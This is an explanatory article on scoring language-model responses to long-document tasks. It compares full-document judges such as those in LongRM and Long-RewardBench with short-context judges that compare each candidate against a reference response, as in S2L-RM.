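# Reward modelling of long-context responses with short-context judges

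## Reward models, context windows and long-context tasks

A reward model scores a language model's responses, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use the scores to select good responses and to train the language model to write more of them. Scoring is harder when the response answers a question about a very long document, such as an annual report or a whole code repository, because the reward model seems to need the document too. Some reward models cannot take in that much text, and others can but judge it badly. One workaround is to omit the document and give the reward model only the question, a known good response, and the response to be scored (the *candidate*).

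The *judge* is the model that scores responses. It may be a reward model in the strict sense, trained on human preferences, or a general language model given a scoring prompt.

### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The label often comes from a human annotator, but it can also come from another AI system or an automatic check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that choices such as the source of the label determine which distinctions the reward model can learn.

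Getting from pairs to scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the idea that every response has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and that a response of strength $p_1$ beats one of strength $p_2$ with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, and this becomes

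$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$. If two responses have equal scores, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make $-\log \sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$ small on average over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. (Anyone who knows some statistics will recognise this as logistic regression on score differences.)

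Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability, so a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". A judge that has never seen the document can therefore score both candidates far too high and still rank them correctly, if its error is about the same for both.

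The model cannot represent some preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, because A's score would have to exceed itself. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) treats this failure on cyclic preferences as a real limitation of the whole approach.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the standard method, which replaces the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a single linear layer. That layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of the response.

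A generative reward model can still write, and it gives its judgment as text, usually with an explanation. The simplest kind needs no special training. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench that instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. The judge must also disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. These instructions are meant to counter bias, since GPT-4, for one, is known to favour longer responses and text that resembles its own.

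Whether a scalar or generative reward model is better depends on its purpose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a single score is opaque and misses finer criteria, but Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to trail scalar ones on the usual tests. On long documents, a scalar model always returns a number, even if the document had no influence on it, while a generative model can fail to follow its instructions and return no usable verdict. These missing verdicts will matter when interpreting the test results.

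### Choosing and training with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to the same prompt, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which orders every pair of responses correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever language model produced the responses. It contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which uses the scores directly to update the language model, and concludes that the importance of accuracy depends on the method.

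Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model (the *policy*) on preference pairs and needs no separate reward model while training runs. In Lambert's account, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy assigns to a response, and $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The number $\beta$ controls how closely the policy has to stay to that copy. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, except that the score of a response is now (up to the factor $\beta$) the log of how much more likely the policy has become to write it. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more than the rejected one.

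A judge can still have a role in DPO, because a person or a model has to label the pairs before training. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets now take their labels from a strong language model. Plain DPO gives every pair equal weight, so the judge contributes only the order of the two responses. For a long-context task, the prompt $x$ contains the document, so the policy has to read it, but the loss does not require the judge to do so.

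The natural measure of a judge is its *preference accuracy*, the share of response pairs on which its choice matches the ground-truth label. Guessing gives 50%. Some tests require a complete ranking instead, which lowers chance accuracy to 16.7% for three responses (one order in six) and 4.2% for four.

For short prompts, a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark mostly carries over to practice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection on mathematics, coding, instruction-following and factual questions, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected. The correlation was weaker for instruction-following and for obscure facts. None of these tasks includes a long document, so the result gives little assurance about how well reward models judge responses to tasks that do.

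### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) use a rate of about 1.33 tokens per English word. At that rate, *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long and *War and Peace* is about 753,000.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), windows grew from 512 tokens for the original Transformer in 2017 to 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020, 100,000 for Claude 2 in July 2023 and a million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Of the models Belcak and colleagues compare, Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and GPT 5.6 Sol has one of 1.05 million, so *War and Peace* fits only in the second. A judge needs a window somewhat larger than the document, because the question, the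 candidate responses and the judge's own explanation must also fit.

A judge may use a long text poorly even when all of it fits in the context window, because the window size is only a limit on how much text the model accepts. Material in the middle of a long prompt tends to have less influence on the output, an effect that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says is commonly called "lost in the middle" or "context rot". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites a finding that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with a nominal window of 128,000 tokens, effectively used about 64,000. That model is now old and the figure should not be applied to current ones, but the distinction between nominal and effective length still holds.

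Reward models are also limited by their training. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) observe in *LongRM* that existing reward models focus on properties of the response itself, such as helpfulness and safety, and neglect whether the response agrees with the text it is about. Some of the judges they tested had inherited a long window from the underlying language model but had seen no long inputs in their training as judges. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a small generative reward model with a native window of 32,000 tokens, had a preference accuracy of 65.4% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens, but only 27.4% at 16,000, half its window, and 16.8% at 32,000.

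Tang and colleagues attribute scores that far below 50% to format failures. The model often did not return a verdict in the form the test required, so its score doesn't show that it preferred the wrong response. Stronger models in the same test did much better.

Cost is a separate objection to long-context judges, even those that read perfectly. Belcak and colleagues found that serving three open-weight models with a window of 256,000 tokens rather than 16,000 made each generated token between 3.6 and 7 times as expensive. For a generative judge that explains its decisions, this increase applies to every token of the explanation in every comparison.

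### Long inputs and long outputs

"Long context" can refer to either of two situations, and they make different demands on a judge.

In a long-input task, answering a short question requires a long body of material. Belcak and colleagues use several benchmarks of this kind, including LOONG, whose questions depend on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers at once. The response may be a paragraph or less, so a judge can read it easily but may have no way to tell whether it is true. The long input can also be the accumulated history of an AI agent's work.

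Other tasks have a short input and a long output. The prompt "Write a 5,000-word story about a lighthouse keeper" has no document attached, so all the length is in the candidate, and removing a document can't help the judge. The judge has to notice if, for example, the name of the keeper's daughter changes in the fourth chapter, or the ending resolves a plot that was never set up. A few tasks, such as translating a novel, have both a long input and a long output, and they are harder than tasks with only one.

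### Putting a reference response in place of the document

*S2L-RM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes a method for scoring responses to long-context tasks with a judge that reads only short texts. The judge receives a short query, the candidate response and a reference response, which is assumed to be good and correct and replaces the long document. A factual verifier (a model that checks claims against a text) first keeps only the candidates close enough to the reference to fall within a "trust region". Any short-context reward model can then score them. The abstract describes the experiments as preliminary and reports accurate preference labels without giving figures, so most of the evidence on whether the method works must come from research on its separate parts.

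A short text may be able to replace a long one. Belcak and colleagues compared models that received the whole input with models that kept it in files and read only the passages they looked up. Selective reading changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by between −0.4 and +40.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and settings, and that of GPT 5.6 Sol by between +1.0 and +30.9. The models also processed roughly the same amount of text as the documents got longer, which suggests that most of these questions need only a small part of the document.

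The largest gains may partly reflect the limits of Opus 4.5's context window, since several benchmarks include inputs too long to fit in it. That explanation is weaker for GPT 5.6 Sol, whose window is five times as large. A more basic reservation is that these models were answering questions rather than judging answers. They could also reread the document, which a judge with only a reference response cannot do.

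So the question is when the judge's preference survives the replacement. Write $q$ for the query, $D$ for the document and $y^*$ for the reference response. Let $r(q, D, y)$ be the score that a judge with complete mastery of the document would give to candidate $y$, and $s(q, y^*, y)$ the score from a judge that sees only the reference. For a pair of candidates $y_1$ and $y_2$, the preference survives if

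$$r(q,D,y_1) - r(q,D,y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s(q,y^*,y_1) - s(q,y^*,y_2)$$

have the same sign. The scores themselves can differ as much as they like, since best-of-N selection and DPO both depend only on the order.

Suppose the document is a 300-page annual report and the query asks why the profit margin fell. The reference response gives two causes, higher freight costs and a write-down of unsold stock. If one candidate gives both causes and another attributes the fall to the exchange rate, the judge can rank them without reading the report. A third candidate gives both causes and adds a strike at one of the factories. If the report mentions the strike and the reference response left it out, this may be the best answer. But the candidate may have made the strike up, and the judge can't tell which is true without the report.

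## How well reward models judge when they read the whole document

A judge given the annual report could check whether there was a strike. The main test of whether judges do this well is Long-RewardBench, which Tang and colleagues introduced in October 2025 together with LongRM, their method for training better long-context judges.

### Where the labels come from

Each item in Long-RewardBench has a question, a document, two to four candidate responses and a correct ordering of those responses. The questions and documents come from existing long-context test sets such as LongBench and InfiniteBench, which also supply a correct answer to each question. Tang and colleagues had a range of language models answer the questions, then ranked the responses by their scores on an automatic metric suited to the task, rather than by human preference. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, which finds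 the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

One response was often made worse on purpose to create a clear difference in quality. In half of the pairs, both responses come from the same model, and the worse one was generated from a damaged input, for example with 4,000 to 32,000 tokens cut out or several thousand tokens of irrelevant text added. The preferred response typically scored 40% to 80% higher on the metric than the rejected one, so a judge that reads the document properly ought to find most of the pairs easy.

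The benchmark has 1,900 items with documents of roughly 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Of these, 1,000 are pairs and 900 are rankings, and the rankings are divided equally among sets of two, three and four responses. The items cover question answering, summarisation, learning from examples in the prompt, safety, citation, code and mathematics.

This construction makes the benchmark unsuitable for testing a judge that receives a reference response instead of the document. If the reference is the golden answer, the judge has the same text that produced the labels. It could then score well by picking the response that shares more words with the reference, without checking whether either response is true.

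Word overlap also penalises good paraphrases. Suppose the golden answer cites "higher freight costs and a write-down of unsold stock". A candidate that says shipping became more expensive and the company marked down goods it couldn't sell is just as correct, but ROUGE-L would give it a low score. A judge that rightly preferred this candidate could then lose the point.

### Accuracy by length

Tang and colleagues began with a smaller study of four generative judges, two with about 8 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. The tasks were questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 items in each of seven length intervals from 0 to 128,000 tokens.

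Below 1,000 tokens, the best judge (Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B) was right almost 100% of the time on the single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four judges were below 50%, and none stayed above 50% at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens. Size didn't help much, since Qwen3-8B did about as well as the judges with 70 billion parameters.

Judges did better in the same paper's larger experiment than in these figures, which taken alone would mean that no judge can cope with even a 3,000-word document. The experiment used the 1,000 pairs, which cover all seven kinds of task. At 4,000 tokens, before any extra training, nine of the twelve generative judges scored above 50%, and Llama-3.3-70B reached 74.9%. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.9% to 80.9% and Qwen2.5-72B from 61.4% to 80.8%.

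The mix of tasks changes with length, so comparing scores across lengths partly compares different tasks. This is a likelier explanation for the higher scores on long documents than the models reading them better than short ones. Over the whole benchmark, 107 of the 140 safety items are in the 4,000-token group, while single-document questions make up 119 of the 265 items at 128,000 tokens and only 17 of the 445 at 4,000.

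Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9% averaged over pairs and rankings, against a stated chance level of 37.5%. The best generative judge that Tang and colleagues trained, a version of Qwen3-8B, scored 43.9%.

### What the low scores measure

The format failures behind Con-J-Qwen2-7B's low scores probably also explain other judges' worst results. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B and Gemma-2-27B-IT both scored exactly 0% on pairs at every length from 16,000 tokens up, which misreading is unlikely to explain.

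The rankings have the same problem. An 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic averaged 55.3% on pairs but scored almost 0% on rankings, even those with only two responses. Its overall average of 29.6% reflects both modest judgment and an apparent inability to produce a ranking in the required form.

Scalar reward models avoid this difficulty. Two 8-billion-parameter models scored 47.6% and 50.1% overall, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro, before Tang and colleagues trained them further. After that training, they scored 50.5% and 52.4%. So 43.9% is the best result for a trained generative judge of about this size, but not for 8-billion-parameter reward models in general.

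Invalid output doesn't explain all the errors. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the better of the two scalar models, got 80.5% of the summarisation pairs right but 41.0% of the two-response rankings. Its ranking errors must be disagreements with the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.6% on the safety part of RewardBench, a short-context benchmark, but 37.9% on the safety pairs in Long-RewardBench. Most of those safety items are among the shortest, so length is a poor explanation for the gap. Some of the labels may be wrong.

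Even the chance level is open to question. The figure of 37.5% assumes that a ranking earns credit only if the whole order is right. But an appendix to the paper defines the ranking score as the share of *positions* that match, so a judge that puts one response out of three in its correct place earns a third of a point. A random order of $N$ responses gets one position right on average, which is a score of $1/N$. With that definition, chance over the whole benchmark is

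$$\frac{1300 \times 50\% + 300 \times 33.3\% + 300 \times 25\%}{1900} \approx 43.4\%.$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro would then score below chance, and the trained Qwen3-8B half a point above chance. I don't think the overall averages are strong evidence either way.

The results on pairs are more reliable than the rankings. The four trained generative judges averaged between 58.4% and 63.9% on pairs across the lengths, well ahead of the three models with 70 billion parameters, the best of which, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 49.0%. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than all four judges, at 65.5%, so only the claim to have beaten that model depends on the rankings.

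### Failure patterns and longer windows

Tang and colleagues found two common failures in what the generative judges wrote. In one, the judge ignored the required format or gave a verdict without using the document. In the other, the explanation contradicted the verdict, such as when a judge says that response A is accurate and response B is invented, then chooses B. They conclude that the judges may have the basic ability to evaluate responses, but lose track of the document and the instructions when the input is long.

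To improve judgments of long documents, Tang and colleagues tried to extend the context window of the small judge, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, from its native 32,000 tokens to 128,000. They tried YaRN, which rescales the numbers that encode each token's position so that positions far beyond the original limit resemble those the model was trained on. Separately, they tried fine-tuning the model on long inputs.

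Both improved the judge somewhat on long documents but made it significantly worse on RewardBench. The judge also developed a strong length bias at the target length of 128,000 tokens. The comparison may be a little unfair to fine-tuning, because the appendix describes the long training inputs as ordinary ones padded or cut to size. Padding exposes a model to high position numbers without putting any useful content at those positions.

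### LongRM

LongRM also trains judges on long inputs, but most of the work goes into the labels. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply correct judgments about documents of 128,000 tokens, and even strong models are unreliable at that length. Tang and colleagues get around this in four steps:

1. Find the passages in the document that matter for judging the responses, and set the rest aside.
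2. Give a strong model the question, the golden answer and only those passages, and have it score and assess each response.
3. Put the discarded text back around the passages until the document reaches the target length.
4. Train the new judge to produce the strong model's judgment from the full-length document.

The training data also includes ordinary short examples, so that the judge doesn't lose its existing skills.

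A further stage of training deals with explanations that contradict the verdict. Several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. The explanation behind the score with the most agreement becomes the good example, $J_w$, and explanations behind scores with little agreement become the bad ones, $J_l$. The judge then trains on a variant of DPO, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|J_w|}\log \pi(J_w \mid q,D,R) - \frac{\beta}{V|J_l|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log \pi(J_l^{(j)} \mid q,D,R) - \gamma\right).$$

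$R$ is the set of candidates, $\pi$ is the probability the judge assigns to a judgment, and $V$ is the number of bad examples (two in these experiments). Unlike plain DPO, this loss needs no frozen copy of the model. It divides by the length of the judgment so long explanations don't dominate. $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the good explanation has to outscore the bad ones. Both stages together took at most 36 hours per model on eight A100 GPUs.

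Some of the gains are large. At 128,000 tokens, Con-J-Qwen2-7B rose from 0.8% to 63.5% after the first stage and 73.9% after the second, while its RewardBench average barely changed (84.4% to 84.3%). Qwen3-8B rose from 25.2% to 87.0% at the same length but lost 3.4 points on RewardBench.

Con-J-Qwen2-7B scored 65.4% at 4,000 tokens both before and after training, and gained 0.4 points at 8,000. Nearly all of its improvement came at lengths where it had been failing to give valid verdicts. That improvement is useful, but training seems to have fixed this failure more than it improved the model's judgment. Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B offers stronger evidence of better judgment, since it already scored 57.0% at 128,000 tokens before training and rose to 81.7%.

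Tang and colleagues also used the trained Con-J judge to choose between pairs of responses, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the responses it chose. This raised the model's average LongBench score from 34.97 to 35.90, whereas fine-tuning on the untrained judge's choices lowered it to 34.56. Both judges read the full document, so the result is little evidence of how well a short-context judge would do working from a reference response.

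The labelling method is more relevant to that question. In steps 1 and 2, Tang and colleagues use a short-input judge to train a long-input one because they expect the short-input judge to be more accurate. But the short-input judge still sees the critical passages, unlike a judge given only a query and a reference response. The experiments also test only the trained judges and don't measure the accuracy of the labels used to train them.

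### Neglect of the context at short lengths

Judges also make poor use of documents for reasons other than length. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model on ordinary dialogues, then deleted more and more of the conversation before the response, starting from the beginning. The model's preference accuracy was 72.0% with the whole conversation and still 68.5% with 90% of it deleted. It fell to 61.8% only when 97% was deleted.

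Part of the explanation is harmless, since the most relevant part of a dialogue tends to come at the end, and that part was removed last. But Dou and colleagues also edited some conversations by hand so that a good response no longer fitted, and the reward model still scored it highly. They conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, scoring the response mostly on its own qualities.

This complicates any test of how well reward models judge without the document. If a reward model wasn't using the document, removing it will barely change the model's accuracy, so a small change doesn't show that the document was unnecessary.

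AttnRM, the training method that Dou and colleagues propose, acts on the model's attention, the set of weights that control how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at a given point. They divide the context into segments of equal length, and a language model picks out the segments that bear on the quality of the response. The reward model then trains to maximise

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)+\frac{a}{2}\big(Z_c+Z_r\big)-\frac{b}{2}\big(S_c+S_r\big).$$

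The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. $Z_c$ and $Z_r$ are the average attention on the relevant segments when the model scores the chosen and the rejected response, and $S_c$ and $S_r$ measure how unevenly that attention is spread over the tokens. Without the last term, the model could raise this average by putting very large weights on a few tokens. Dou and colleagues set $a$ to 0.5 and $b$ to 0.2.

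A policy trained with the resulting reward model, AttnRM, won more comparisons than it lost against a policy trained with a standard reward model. On prompts about helpfulness, it won 38% and lost 22%, with the rest tied. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won 62% and lost 29%. These inputs are dialogues and forum posts, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a 100,000-token report.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models judging whether responses stick to a supplied text. They tested 14 open-weight language models of up to 27 billion parameters and specialist reward models, excluding items longer than 4,096 tokens. Before further training, the models were only slightly better than chance.

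The researchers scored each response by the probability that the general language model assigned to it, rather than asking the model for a verdict. On this benchmark they summed the tokens' log-probabilities, which favours short responses. A prompted judge might do better. Still, training on suitable preference pairs raised accuracy on their legal benchmark by as much as 25.6 points, so at least some of the weakness comes from what reward models learn rather than the length of what they read.

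### Newer judges on the same benchmark

The judges in the original Long-RewardBench experiments are now old. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026), of Scale AI, re-ran a sample of the pairs with much newer judges. The paper is mainly about decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. It compares 14 of them with generative judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

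The sample has 243 pairs, with length labels from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters, accepts at most 65,536 tokens and rejected 27 pairs. The table gives preference accuracy on the other 216, counting missing verdicts as wrong.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Number of pairs* | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 | 216 |
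| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 70.8 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 69.0 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 | 62.5 |
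| d1-ultra (decision model, 32K window) | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.6 shows no clear decline in accuracy with length. Kev-4B does about as well as the larger judges at 4,000 tokens, but it loses nearly 20 points at 8,000 and does not regain them at longer lengths. Over the whole table, it is 19.4 points behind GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 18.5 points behind GPT-5.6 without it. If the 27 pairs Kev-4B couldn't read count as wrong, its accuracy drops to 55.6%.

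The result for d1-ultra mostly reflects its context window of 32,000 tokens. It left 92 of the 243 pairs unanswered and got none of the 64K group right, but it was correct on 73.8% of the pairs it answered. Microsoft Decision-1, which has the same window, followed much the same pattern.

These samples are small. With 59 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the nine pairs in the 64K column are too few to support any conclusion. The length labels are also imprecise. Of the 27 pairs too long for Kev-4B, nine are labelled 16K and ten are labelled 32K, so some documents must be far longer than their labels indicate.

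The re-run also casts doubt on the original scores. Kev-4B's 78.0% at 4,000 tokens is 20 points above what Tang and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro at that length. The pairs are not identical, but such a small model is unlikely to read a short document so much better. The difference in prompts probably matters more. Tang and colleagues required an explanation with each verdict, while Subramanian asked the generative judges only for a verdict and a probability. Fewer than 1% of these judges' outputs were invalid across all the benchmarks in Subramanian's paper.

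The case for leaving out the document is as strong as ever for a judge with a 32,000-token window, which can't give a verdict at all if a longer document is included. It is also strong for a small judge like Kev-4B, which is competitive on short inputs but poor on longer ones. These limits are reasons to keep the input short, but not necessarily to leave out the whole document. Subramanian suggests finding the relevant passages first and giving the judge only those.

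Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Jev 1.14 fell in between. All three scored about 10 points or more below GPT-5.6 but still judged roughly 70% of the pairs correctly. Judges given a short input would have to be more accurate than that to justify leaving out the full document.

Accuracy is no longer much of a reason to give GPT-5.6 a short context instead of the whole document, at least up to the lengths in this sample. Nobody has shown that this holds at 128,000 tokens or beyond. The remaining reason is cost. At the list price that Subramanian assumes, $2 per million input tokens, scoring 16 candidates one at a time against a 64,000-token document costs about $2.05 for the input alone. If the judge instead reads a total of 1,000 tokens per candidate, made up of the question, a reference response and the candidate, the input costs about 3 cents, plus the cost of producing the reference.

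## Scoring a candidate from the query and a reference response

In *S2L-RM*, the judge compares a candidate with an answer that somebody already trusts, instead of checking it against the document.

### The steps of S2L-RM

The abstract of *S2L-RM* doesn't specify the details of each step, so the version below fills them in with the simplest choices.

1. Obtain a reference response $y^*$ to the query $q$ about the document $D$. It can come from a person, an existing dataset or a model that reads $D$.
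2. Collect candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$, usually by sampling them from the policy, which also reads $D$.
3. Run a factual verifier on each candidate and keep those whose facts are close enough to the reference. If $d$ measures factual disagreement and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, the candidates that remain are $T = \{y_i : d(y_i, y^*) \le \varepsilon\}$.
4. Give a short-context reward model the query, the reference and one candidate from $T$ at a time, and record the score $s(q, y^*, y_i)$.
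5. Rank the candidates in $T$ by score, for best-of-N selection or to label pairs for DPO.

Only steps 1 and 2 involve the document $D$. Because $s(q, y^*, y)$ replaces $r(q, D, y)$, $D$ can affect the score only through the information about it in the reference $y^*$.

The set $T$ is the trust region. In numerical optimisation, a trust region is the area around a point where a simple approximation to a complicated function is good enough to use. Here the complicated function is $r$, the approximation is $s$, and the point is the reference. Two candidates that agree with the reference on the facts differ mainly in clarity, order and tone, which a judge can assess from the text alone. If a candidate disagrees with the reference on the facts, the judge has to guess which of them the document supports.

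How to treat candidates outside the trust region is left open, and the choice matters in DPO. If the developer discards them, every remaining pair consists of two factually acceptable responses, so the policy learns to write clearer answers but gets no pairs in which a response loses because of a factual error. Ranking the excluded candidates last would supply those pairs, but the verifier alone would determine which response is preferred, and any good candidate it excluded by mistake would become a rejected response in training.

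Any short-context reward model works for step 4, so a developer can swap in a better one without retraining it on long inputs. However, an ordinary scalar reward model is trained on prompts and responses, so it has no separate input for a reference. The obvious solution is to put the reference in the prompt, with a sentence explaining that it is a correct answer.

The reward model wasn't trained to treat the reference as a standard, so it might make little use of it, just as Dou and colleagues' reward model made little use of the conversation before a response. This should matter less inside the trust region, where the verifier has already dealt with most factual errors. If the judge is a general language model, the scoring prompt can include an explanation of what the reference is for.

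For comparison, *LongReward* (2024) keeps the document and uses a language model to score four qualities of each response. The model scores helpfulness and logicality from the query and the response, since these depend little on the document. For faithfulness, it splits the response into factual statements and checks each against passages retrieved from the document. For completeness, it extracts what is relevant to the question from each segment of the document and assesses the response against these extracts.

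In *S2L-RM*, the judge has to assess both faithfulness and completeness using the reference instead of the document. It can assess faithfulness when the candidate makes the same claims as the reference or contradicts them, but it can assess completeness only if the reference is itself complete.

### Three forms of score

A judge can use the three-part input to return a number, a probability of beating the reference, or a yes/no verdict.

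A scalar reward model with the reference in its prompt gives each candidate a score. These scores rank all the candidates, usually without ties. Scores for different queries aren't comparable, because a different reference can raise or lower all of them. The scores alone are also not enough to tell whether the reference had any influence. One way to test this is to replace the reference with a wrong one and see whether the ranking changes. If it doesn't, the judge is scoring the candidates on their own qualities.

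A candidate can be scored by the probability that it beats the reference. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight language model, describes a reward of this kind for tasks whose answers cannot be checked objectively. A generative reward model reasons about a response and a fixed reference, then outputs its confidence that the response would win. StepFun converts this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses that as the reward.

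Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reference cancels out of the comparison between two candidates. Let $g(y)$ be the score that the judge implicitly gives to response $y$. The win probability is then

$$w(y) = \sigma\big(g(y) - g(y^*)\big),$$

and for two candidates

$$\log\frac{w(y_1)}{1-w(y_1)} - \log\frac{w(y_2)}{1-w(y_2)} = g(y_1) - g(y_2).$$

So a strong and a weak reference should give the same ranking if the judge's preferences fit the model. Inconsistent rankings break this assumption, and are discussed further with the conditions for leaving out the document. The cancellation also assumes that $g$ doesn't depend on the reference. That is plausible when the judge only compares the candidate with the reference, but not when it also relies on the reference for facts.

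The size of the reward depends on the reference. Suppose two candidates are one point apart. If one is half a point above the reference and the other half a point below, their win probabilities are 62% and 38%. If they are five and six points below it, the probabilities are 0.67% and 0.25%. Best-of-N selection would choose the same candidate in either case. But reinforcement learning uses the rewards themselves, so in the second case the candidates could look almost equally bad. A useful reference is therefore about as good as the candidates.

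StepFun adds several corrections to the basic comparison. A length penalty reduces the reward model's confidence in a response, which discourages the policy from writing ever longer answers. Responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get a reward of zero.

The reward model starts from StepFun's fine-tuned language model and is trained by reinforcement learning on preference pairs, with a loss much like that of a scalar reward model. A second model, MetaRM, reduces the training reward when the judge picks the right response for a bad reason. Over 200 training steps, policies trained with the MetaRM version did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark than those trained with the plain version. This gain supports checking the judge's reasoning, but it doesn't measure the benefit of a reference response.

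The yes/no verdict is the simplest of the three forms. For science and mathematics problems, StepFun gives the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the question, the student's answer and the reference answer, and the model must return "True" or "False". This is the three-part input, but nothing is missing here because the question contains the whole problem.

The grader first checks that the final answer is equivalent to the reference, apart from rounding, and then checks every step of the working. A response fails if it reaches the right number through a mistaken step or gets only three out of four sub-questions right. Over 450 training steps, model-based graders did 2.0% better on average than Math-Verify, a program that checks answers by fixed rules.

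*QwenLong-L1* (2025) applies a yes/no verdict to long-context tasks, as part of a method for training models to reason over long inputs. Strict matching would reject valid answers in different words, so it combines a rule-based check with the verdict of a language model by taking the larger of the two:

$$\text{reward} = \max(v_{\text{rule}}, v_{\text{judge}}), \qquad v_{\text{rule}}, v_{\text{judge}} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

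A response passes if either the rule or the judge accepts it. If the rule doesn't recognise "sixty days" as "60 days", the judge can correct the error. The judge can't correct the rule when it accepts a wrong answer, and any wrong answer that the judge accepts also passes.

The judge can be a very small model, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. *QwenLong-L1* justifies this choice on the grounds that comparing answers is relatively simple. This is plausible when the answer is a date or a sum of money, but less so when it is a three-paragraph explanation of why a profit margin fell.

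A verdict can't separate two responses that both pass. If $k$ of sixteen candidates pass, the verdicts order $k(16-k)$ of the 120 possible pairs, which is at most 64. If all sixteen pass or all fail, DPO has no pairs to train on.

### A worked example

Suppose a long commercial lease is the document, and the query asks when the tenant may end the lease early and on what terms. The reference response says that the tenant may leave after month 18, with 60 days' notice and a payment of two months' rent. There are three candidates:

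- Candidate A gives the same terms in different words.
- Candidate B gives the same notice period and payment, but says the tenant may leave after month 12.
- Candidate C gives all the terms in the reference and adds that the tenant owes no payment if the landlord has sold the building. The lease does contain this exception, in a schedule near the end, but the reference omits it.

A judge with thorough knowledge of the lease would rank C first, because the exception could save the tenant two months' rent, followed by A and then B.

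A judge with the three-part input can detect that A agrees with the reference and that B contradicts it on the month. A verifier should already have excluded B. However, neither has access to the lease. Both treat the reference as correct, so if the lease did say month 12, they would reject the correct answer with just as much confidence.

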